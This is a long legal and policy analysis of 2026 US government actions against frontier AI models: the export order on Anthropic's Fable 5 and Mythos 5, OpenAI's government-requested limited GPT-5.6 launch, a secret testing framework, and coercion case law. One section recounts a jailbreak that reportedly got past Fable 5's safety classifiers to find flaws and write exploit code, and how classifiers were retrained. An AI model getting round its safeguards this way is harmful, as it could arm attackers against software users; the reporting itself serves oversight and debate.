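Lutnick partly lifted the order on June 26. He wrote to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees, or to let its own foreign employees use it. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Fable 5 stayed under the order, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time." Mythos 5 came back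 first even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes some sense because officials knew exactly who would be using it.

On June 30 Lutnick wrote again to say that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, not June 30 as some accounts say. By then Mythos 5 had returned only to the approved American organisations, and Anthropic was still talking to the government about its other Glasswing partners, some of them abroad.

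DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic lists further commitments. It will give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and assign staff to help test them. It will also report serious jailbreaks quickly, show officials its threat research before publishing it, and set aside a large amount of computing power for government testing. Anthropic says some of this continues work it was already doing. No statute required these commitments. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a "fragile truce".

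### What the jailbreak showed

Anthropic says the researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards worked for Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to senior officials, who were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access, according to Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*.

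Rozenshtein relays David Sacks's account of the government's request and Anthropic's refusal. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which summarises press reports, describes a bypass that unlocked the model's unrestricted abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working code to exploit them. If that is right, anyone who knew the bypass could turn Fable 5 into something close to Mythos 5.

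On June 12, Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any special technique.

By June 30, after reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government for two weeks, Anthropic had disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had left out. Anthropic reports that eight other models all produced the same demonstration when it gave them the same task, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own less capable models, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer.

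Anthropic has the better evidence about what the Amazon report showed, because it named the models it tested and anyone with access to them can try to repeat the result. If a Chinese model could do the same thing, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from China. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, but it is hard to reconcile with talk of a cyber weapon.

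The tests do not show whether the same technique, pushed further, would have produced something worse. Anthropic's answer depends on its classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation. They block dangerous requests and, as a safety margin, many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic says the Amazon technique got into that margin and no further. It also says that after thousands of hours of trying, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. It expects that somebody eventually will.

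What Anthropic did next gives Sacks's account some support. Within the two weeks it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, so it could evidently have done what officials say they asked for. However, the new classifier also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

### From the statute to the letter

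The legal authority for the order comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which authorises the Commerce Department to control exports of goods and know-how that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implements the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use another controlled item. The plans for a jet engine are technology in this sense because a factory needs them to build the engine.

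BIS usually controls exports through a published list that shows which items need a licence for which countries. An exporter looks up its product and applies for a licence if it needs one, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. BIS can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of who will receive it or how they will use it.

An is-informed letter lets BIS impose that kind of requirement at once, without asking for public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before issuing a public rule. Lutnick's letter instead covered everyone in the world who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, a breadth Just Security calls unprecedented.

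The order could apply to people inside the United States through the deemed export rule. Under 15 C.F.R. 734.13(b), a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as exporting it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency.

Lutnick cited two provisions, and both fit the order badly, for different reasons. Under 15 C.F.R. 744.22, BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported capabilities provide a factual basis for such a risk, but it knows of no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreigner regardless of country. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce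 also never explained which military-intelligence uses the models served.

The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of ECRA and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It is not tied to a list of hostile countries, so it suits a worldwide order better. But Congress wrote the section around a process in which several agencies identify such technologies and the public can comment. A court would probably have asked whether the government had ever put AI models through that process.

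Both provisions also apply only if the model is something BIS can control. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce did not say which other items the models were needed to develop, produce or use, although the definition of technology depends on that. The EAR's definition does include the word "models", but the word was already there by 1996.

Even if Commerce overcame these obstacles, it would still have to identify an export. Anthropic offered only hosted access, so customers never received the weights. The export might have been the weights, some of the model's answers, or use of the model itself.

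### The weights

Rozenshtein thinks export rules apply most clearly to the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. According to the Harvard essay too, giving a foreign employee the weights is probably a release of technology. Sending them to a data centre in another country would presumably also be an export.

One counterargument is that only machines can use weights, so they resemble object code, the form of a program that computers run and people cannot read. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code. But BIS classified weights as technology in the only control it wrote specifically for them.

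That control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week in office, in January 2025, mainly to manage where advanced chips went. The rule added certain advanced closed-weight models to the control list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary. It excluded all open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, as the law firm King & Spalding noted. It also covered weights that a company produced abroad using chips made with American technology.

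Companies would have had to comply from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026, although many accounts, including Rozenshtein's and the Harvard essay, treat it as gone by June because of that announcement. When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the regulations therefore still contained a control on model weights that his department had told officials not to enforce.

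Enforcing it would not have achieved what he wanted anyway. A control on weights affects the few people with access to them, who at Anthropic are its own staff. Rozenshtein points out that such a control might have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

### An answer from the model

Rozenshtein also considers whether a model's answer to a single request could be an export. Suppose someone in another country asks for working code to break into a certain kind of router, and the model supplies it. The EAR cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks, so information needed to develop or use them could count as technology. If it does, sending the answer abroad is an export, just as emailing the same text would be.

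Treating the model's answers as what is released avoids most of the trouble over what counts as a release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But this theory cannot easily support the order Commerce issued, because few answers from a general-purpose model involve controlled items. A foreign student who wants help with an essay, for example, receives no controlled technology. Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were so unreliable that only a total ban could block the dangerous answers, which returns the case to the disputed jailbreak. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick's letter applied to the models and did not mention individual answers, and that answers nobody has asked for yet do not exist.

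A narrower order could have named kinds of cyberattack information and required a licence to share them with foreigners. Anthropic could have complied by tightening its filters, which is roughly how the dispute ended.

### Use of the hosted model

Only the broadest theory, that using the model is itself an export, covers everyone the order covered. That theory departs from BIS advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules as long as the provider did not hand over technology or source code. Businesses relied widely on those opinions, and Mayer Brown found them still posted on the bureau's website at the end of June.

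BIS took a similar position in a 2016 rule on what it means to release technology. The Harvard essay quotes BIS as saying that "potential access" is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A foreign engineer with a key to a room full of blueprints has received no technology until the engineer reads them. A Fable 5 user has even less access, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code and has no way to reach them.

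Commerce's most promising reply is to point to distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's answers, which Anthropic itself has complained about. If enough access lets someone reproduce much of what the model can do, Commerce could argue that providing access transfers the technology.

The Harvard essay compares distillation with reverse-engineering object code. A skilled programmer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. It is hard to see why distillation should be treated differently. However, the exclusion concerns releases to foreigners inside the United States, and a company that sends object code abroad may well be exporting software. For users in other countries, the better argument is that Anthropic sends them no copy of the program. Distillation also takes a vast number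 of queries, so it might justify limiting heavy users, but it is no reason to cut off someone who asks ten questions a day.

Commerce could make a more basic argument from the purpose of the law. Export controls exist to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries, and a spy agency that wants to find flaws in American software gains almost as much from using Mythos 5 as from owning it. That is a good reason to change the law, and Congress has considered doing so. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, a November 18, 2026 analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that BIS had supported the bill. It had not become law by that date.

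Judges are wary of drawing firm conclusions from a bill that has not passed, since members of Congress may vote for one just to remove doubt about existing law. The bureau's support for the bill is harder to dismiss, because an agency seldom lobbies for a power it thinks it already has. Of the three theories, this one fits Lutnick's order best but has the weakest basis in the existing rules.

### Published software and other statutes

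The EAR does not cover software or information that is already public, even if its export would otherwise be controlled. The Harvard essay calls this exclusion, in 15 C.F.R. 734.7, a "plausible out" for Anthropic. The company had made Fable 5 available to hundreds of millions of people, and charging for it would not matter much because the rule treats a subscription open to any buyer as a form of publication.

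Anthropic had given the public access to Fable 5 without publishing the model itself, since nobody could download it. But Commerce could not rely on that distinction without weakening its own case. If letting people use a model counts as releasing it, Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the public before the letter arrived, and if it doesn't, there was probably no export. Mythos 5 is different because Anthropic gave it only to partners it had chosen.

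The exclusion matters far more for open weights. Once a developer has posted weights for anyone to download, it can argue strongly that they are published and that the EAR no longer apply to them.

The administration might have tried the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most American sanctions. The Treasury has used it to stop companies from providing some cloud-based services to Russia, a precedent for controlling a service. But Congress barred the president from using it against "informational materials", which arguably include an AI model's answers. The Treasury also has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

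### A developer in Toronto, an employee in San Francisco and a customer in Ohio

Three hypothetical people were using Fable 5 on the morning of June 12: a Canadian programmer in Toronto with an ordinary subscription, a French citizen on a work visa who is employed by Anthropic in San Francisco and has access to the weights, and a US citizen in Ohio who used the model for bookkeeping.

| | Did the order cover them? | If the weights are the export | If an answer is the export | If use is the export |
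|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian in Toronto | Yes | Not reached | Only for answers containing controlled technology | Reached |
| French employee in San Francisco | Yes | Reached | Only for answers containing controlled technology | Reached |
| US citizen in Ohio | No | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

The example of the Canadian programmer shows how far the order went beyond the rules Lutnick cited. 15 C.F.R. 744.22 does not cover Canada, and nobody had suggested that the programmer worked for a spy agency. Unless a court accepted that using a hosted model is an export, Commerce could restrict only the occasional answer that contained controlled technology.

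Commerce's case was strongest for the French employee, who could open the model weights, so the deemed-export rule applies roughly as BIS intended. The order would not have covered the same person with a green card. The June 26 letter allowed Anthropic's foreign staff to work with Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5, so for four days the French employee could apparently use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, although the two have the same underlying weights.

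The order does not cover an American customer in Ohio under any reading. That customer lost Fable 5 because Anthropic could not tell an American from a Canadian there. An internet address gives a rough location but not citizenship, and a mistake could have led to criminal penalties. To verify citizenship, Anthropic would have had to collect and check passports or similar documents from hundreds of millions of people in one evening.

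The same difficulty explains why Lutnick's June 26 letter covered the foreign employees of every listed organisation. Without that provision, a bank or power company would have had to sort its security staff by nationality before using Mythos 5.

### The Legion suit

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order in the federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion is an American company that makes litigation software and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada.

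Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its product around the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reported that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he feared the government could do the same to OpenAI or anyone else. The company asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction in the meantime, according to The Next Web (2026).

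Legion argued mainly that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA, because remote use of a model is not a release. It also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials. Legion had good reason to lead with the statute's limits, because Congress exempted decisions under ECRA from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that normally let a company challenge an agency's reasoning. A plaintiff generally has to show that the department exceeded its statute or violated the Constitution, not just that its decision was careless. Legion might also have had to explain why a customer should be able to contest a letter addressed to its supplier, although its contract and its Canadian staff gave it a better answer than most customers would have.

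No judge decided these questions. Legion voluntarily dropped its claims days after Commerce lifted the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, July 7, 2026), since it had its model back and little left to sue over. A company that loses a model for two or three weeks will usually get it back before a court rules, because courts rarely resolve a new question of statutory law that fast. A developer under a longer order would have more time to get a ruling but would lose more money while it waited.

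### Testimony in July and a new rule in November

Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, defended the order at a House budget hearing in July. He said no interagency review had taken place and none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). Unlike a licence application, an is-informed letter does not need to go through the State, Defense and Energy departments, so imposing a licence requirement takes fewer checks than granting a licence.

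Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, asked about the reported warning from Amazon's chief executive. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. The order "wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said the job belonged to CAISI, whose researchers, by Anthropic's account, thought the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler's and Anthropic's accounts could both be true if CAISI reached that view only after the order, or if officials judged that even very strong safeguards were not enough for this model. Publishing the evaluation would show which explanation is right.

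Kessler also said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the president's June order. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policies increasingly came in private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic had objected on similar grounds, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a legal power to block dangerous models days before the export order.

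BIS issued a public rule in November, but it concerns chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. WilmerHale notes that BIS had long said that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR, and doubts that the bureau has authority for every part of the new rule without the Remote Access Security Act. Still, BIS has a stronger legal basis here than it had in June, because chips are exported physical goods and BIS is attaching conditions to their use.

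The November rule, which took effect on November 19, also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and with it removed the entry for model weights from BIS's control list, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. BIS can still try to restrict a model by letter. In June, Mayer Brown had suggested that BIS could identify the technical features that worried it and publish them in a temporary category of the list, so that every developer would know the threshold in advance. The threshold BIS published in November instead measures the computing power of chips.

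## GPT-5.6: a release limited at the government's request

President Trump signed an order inviting developers to show the government their new models ten days before the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic. OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 when it saw what happened to Fable 5. The White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch, and it agreed.

### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, which Trump signed on June 2, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework, according to the text in the Federal Register. The benchmark measures a model's cybersecurity capabilities to determine whether it is a "covered frontier model". Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, notes that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision and can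 do so without a request from the developer.

Under the order, the government's 30 days with a model come before its release to trusted partners, who get it early to protect critical infrastructure. The public could wait much longer, though news reports often describe the 30 days as the period before public release.

Section 3(c), the clause disclaiming any licensing requirement, establishes only that Section 3 itself does not authorise a licensing system. It does not stop officials from using powers they claim under another law, and the Commerce Department relied on the export-control statute for its June 12 export order. The White House has nonetheless treated the clause as a ban on mandatory licensing, and the Center for American Progress calls the export order a "stark contradiction" of it. Under Section 5(c), the order that contains both clauses gives nobody a right they can enforce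 in court.

Administration officials had disagreed about how far the order should go. Some had talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, and a May draft would have given the government 90 days with each model, according to Tech Policy Press. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. Trump signed the 30-day version twelve days later.

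OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic also welcomed it. Tillipman, who studies government contracting, thinks the companies had good reasons to support it. They expected to help write the framework, and a working voluntary system is the best argument against a compulsory one. They also sell to the government, and agencies can favour suppliers that take part. An agency might at first score participants' bids higher and later refuse to consider bids from anyone else, without Congress passing a licensing law.

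OpenAI and Anthropic had already been voluntarily letting the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examine their models since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. About a week after Trump signed the order, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments.

### OpenAI's limited preview

Fable 5 was still off the market on Wednesday, June 24, when, according to The Information, Altman told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the government had asked. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government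 had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI opened the preview on June 26 to about 20 companies and wrote that it had told the government about their participation. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman had been blunter in a memo to employees, telling them that the government was approving access one customer at a time. OpenAI would have kept the choice of customers if it had only given officials a list, but not if it had to wait for them to approve each one.

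In its launch statement, OpenAI objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted a short delay while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. OpenAI's own safety rules did not require the delay. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, fell below the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's tests on Chrome and Firefox code, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI still gave its own uncertainty about the model as a reason for releasing it in phases.

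CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone the next day, thirteen days after the preview began. A White House official rejected the word "cleared", telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

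The Wall Street Journal reported, and other outlets repeated, that the White House had put similar pressure on Anthropic in the spring by objecting to the company's plan to give Mythos Preview to more organisations. Anthropic expanded access on June 2, and it is not publicly known whether the White House still objected by then. Unlike the request to OpenAI, this objection concerned a model that already had customers.

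Anthropic also had its own reasons for restricting Mythos Preview, so an organisation still waiting for the model in May could not have known whether the company or the White House was blocking its access.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework at the end of July and went through it with selected companies on August 4. They decided not to publish it. One White House official explained that the government does not have to broadcast something just because it is unclassified (quoted from Axios in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, 2026).

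Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from people who attended those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but it defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor the risk. It excludes open models and doesn't restrict them after release, though officials might add them later, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Several parts of the administration share the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Testing a nearly finished model shows officials what customers will get, but a delay at that point also hurts the developer most.

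During the 30 days, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit employees' access. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, interprets this limit as applying to the company's own employees. If that is right, the framework also covers internal deployment, although the June order mentions only release to outsiders.

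Protect Democracy sued on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records, after four agencies did not produce the framework. The government handed over 132 pages in mid-September. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had identified as matching a narrowed request.

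The government had to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog's summary of that list, describes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The other records are 28 emails to AI companies and one Commerce Department letter, which identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. They date from June 25 to September 17.

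These records are hard to reconcile with the official's statement that the government grants no permission. A developer may be legally free to ignore such an email, but officials were evidently approving named customers, as Altman's memo had described. They were still doing so ten weeks after GPT-5.6 went on general sale.

Protect Democracy had also asked for records showing the legal authority for the framework. The government identified only one document, a draft of the executive order dated May 24 that included discussion of the matter with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and withheld that too.

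### When a request becomes a threat

Officials may ask companies for almost anything. A health department can urge restaurants to use less salt, and a mayor can ask a newspaper to hold a story. A request becomes unlawful when officials use the threat of government power to suppress speech they could not lawfully suppress directly.

The Supreme Court set out this rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission, created to protect young people from obscene books, sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. One distributor stopped supplying the listed books. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, and it argued that it was only giving advice. The Court held that it was running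 a system of censorship, because people do not lightly ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats".

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the rule to a regulator with real powers, Maria Vullo, who supervised insurance companies in New York. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which lobbies for gun owners, alleged that Vullo had told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that her department would go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. She also issued letters encouraging insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to the NRA. The justices unanimously held that Vullo's conduct, if it happened as alleged, violated the First Amendment.

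Courts deciding such cases commonly consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing. The *Vullo* Court treated these factors as a guide. None is decisive alone. Even a polite letter can be coercive if the recipient has good reason to fear the sender.

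Despite its victory, the NRA could not collect damages from Vullo. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that she was immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A company or customer challenging a White House request would therefore do better to seek a court order stopping the practice than to sue for damages.

### The request to OpenAI under the *Vullo* factors

As far as outsiders know, the wording favours the government. OpenAI, Altman and the White House all describe a request, and nobody has reported that an official threatened OpenAI. But the request is not public, and a lawsuit might turn up messages worded differently.

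The two White House offices that asked for the limit have no power to license or fine an AI developer and can only refer matters to someone else. The same was true of the Rhode Island commission, which still lost in court. OpenAI also knew that the Commerce Department could act within hours, because it had just seen the department do so. Commerce's legal authority over a hosted model was doubtful, but OpenAI could have lost its newest product while lawyers argued over that authority.

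OpenAI's public statements are the government's best evidence that the company did not feel threatened. OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary, contrasted it with Anthropic's and presented the delay as the quickest way to a full launch. But the statements can also support the opposite conclusion. A company would see a limited launch as the quickest way to a full one if it expected something worse to happen otherwise, and few companies would accuse the White House of bullying while waiting for its agreement.

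As evidence of the consequences of refusing, the plaintiff would point to the Fable 5 shutdown. A senior White House official, speaking anonymously to Politico, called the order "a last resort" after officials had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Sacks also described a request, a refusal and then an order. If both accounts are accurate, the administration had publicly shown that a refusal could lead to an order. The government would answer that it acted against Anthropic because of a specific jailbreak, and that OpenAI had no reason to expect an order unless someone found something comparable in GPT-5.6.

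Jeffrey Kessler's July warning to Congress about the tools his bureau could use would make a later request easier to challenge. OpenAI had agreed to limit GPT-5.6 before the warning, but every developer approached since then has been able to take it into account.

A judge could find coercion plausible on this evidence, but it is much less clear that officials suppressed speech. Rhode Island wanted books off the shelves because of their content, and Vullo was accused of punishing the NRA's views. The White House wanted to delay access to a tool that might help people break into computers, and nobody has reported that officials objected to any opinion GPT-5.6 expressed. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) points out that it is unsettled whether a model's weights are speech. OpenAI was not publishing weights anyway, so a plaintiff would have to argue that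 the model's answers are speech, or that its customers have a right to receive them.

If that argument failed, a plaintiff could still argue that officials had used a threat to obtain a power Congress never gave them. But the plaintiff would need a government decision to challenge, and the government would deny having made one.

### Who could sue

OpenAI could have sued, since a company that complies with a threat can still challenge it. But it had little reason to, because it got a general release in thirteen days, sells to the government and was negotiating the terms for its next models. Litigation would probably have taken longer than the delay.

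*Bantam Books* supports a suit by the customers who had to wait, because the Court let the publishers sue even though the commission had written only to distributors. It reasoned that a distributor who loses a few titles has little incentive to go to court, so the censorship might go unchallenged if the publishers could not sue. Likewise, a developer that accepts a two-week delay to stay on good terms with Washington has little incentive to sue, while a start-up that has built its business on OpenAI's models could lose much more from the delay.

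*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided less than a month after *Vullo*, is the main obstacle. Two states and five social-media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case. The platforms had their own reasons to restrict such posts and had begun doing so before most of the contacts with officials. The users could not show that a particular official had caused a particular removal. Because they wanted an order governing future conduct, they also had to show that such removals were likely to happen to them again.

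GPT-5.6 customers could prove causation far more easily than the plaintiffs in *Murthy*. Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI was launching the model in limited preview at the government's request, instead of openly as it had planned. No platform in *Murthy* had said anything so direct. The government would point to OpenAI's statement that its own uncertainty was one reason for a phased release, but that does not explain why OpenAI dropped a wider launch it had already planned. A customer waiting for Mythos Preview in May would have had a much weaker claim, because Anthropic had publicly given its own reasons for restricting the model.

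Proving that it will happen again is harder. A customer's claim for access to the model became moot when OpenAI released it on July 9. Courts make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to litigate and are likely to recur between the same parties. This case would fit if the customer could show that it also wanted early access to the next model. The government's emails clearing partners as late as September would support that argument, but the framework's secrecy would weaken it, because a customer cannot easily predict how officials will apply rules it has never seen.

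Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over Fable 5, had a formal order to challenge, but the order ended before the company got a ruling. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, later gave a declaration supporting Protect Democracy's suit.

### What a court could review

A plaintiff with standing would also need a final agency decision to challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act, meaning one that settles a matter and has legal consequences. The government would argue that its request settled nothing because OpenAI could have refused. An email clearing one customer and leaving out another looks more like a decision, but the developer could still have ignored it without breaking the law.

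Courts can review a government decision even when it is secret, and judges can read classified evidence in private. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged President Obama's order, issued on national security grounds, to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and to reply before it lost its property. A developer whose model the NSA had designated could ask for the same. But the order against Ralls took away property the company already owned, and a developer that agreed to wait would first have to show that the government had taken anything from it.

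Courts would probably defer to the NSA on whether a model could break into a power grid's computers. They are better placed to ask whether officials followed their own rules, gave a reason and treated similar companies alike. Without the framework, a plaintiff cannot frame those questions well. CAISI also no longer publishes assessments that outsiders could compare with the government's decisions. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported, citing former officials, that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

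A judge can decide the FOIA suit without ruling on whether the framework is lawful. The government says that releasing the seven pages could cause "grave damage to national security". It also relies on a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information and on an exemption that covers internal deliberations and legal advice. In August a White House official had described the framework as unclassified. The judge may read the document privately and could ask when officials classified it and why they had already shown it to several companies. The government can fairly protect test questions that an adversary could study, but it would have more trouble justifying secrecy for a deadline or a definition.

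### Voluntary cooperation or licensing

Adam Conner argues that this is effectively licensing, both in *The Many Open Questions* and in an article for the Center for American Progress, where he works. He says officials now set the standards, decide who gets a model early and determine when the public gets it. He warns that because the rules aren't public, a president could give one political party's committee early access to a model and deny it to the other's. Nobody has reported this happening, but outsiders would have no good way to find out.

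Conner works for a liberal think tank, but critics on the right make the same charge. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary approval system in disguise and said the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 episodes confirmed this.

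The administration's defence starts with the fact that no law punishes a developer for releasing a model without asking. Companies had shared models with CAISI for two years before the government used export controls against them. In May the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, cited that record as proof that the government could get the testing it needed without coercive powers. This is a good argument for voluntary testing, but a weaker defence of what happened in June, when officials used a coercive power against one developer and then made a request to its rival.

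The delay was also short and limited to one family of models. Congress had passed no law on the subject, and officials could not have waited for one when a new model was days from launch. Some critics accept much of this. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks a security review before release is reasonable in principle, and Conner thinks the government may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model.

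The need for speed explains the June request better than it explains the framework, because by August officials had had two months to write rules, and they chose to keep them secret. De Mooy wants them to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, set a deadline after which the developer may release the model, give written reasons, and let the developer appeal to another authority. The tests could stay classified. She points out that for decades the government published the strength of encryption that needed an export licence but kept its methods for assessing encryption secret.

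A company that is refused an ordinary export licence is told so and can appeal. OpenAI could not appeal the government's request, and the companies left out of its preview received no government decision at all. The informal process delayed OpenAI by thirteen days, which is probably less time than a formal licence would have taken. But a smaller developer might reasonably prefer the licence if it has no staff to send to Washington and no chief executive whose calls officials return.

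## The Pentagon's threat to compel supply of Claude

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth openly threatened Anthropic with an order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) unless it supplied Claude to the armed forces on the Pentagon's terms. Four months later, the White House asked OpenAI for a limited launch of GPT-5.6, but nobody has reported that it threatened the company.

### The contract dispute

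Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein notes that the Pentagon had agreed to both limits. In January 2026, however, Hegseth directed officials in an AI strategy memorandum to add standard "any lawful use" language to all the department's AI contracts within 180 days.

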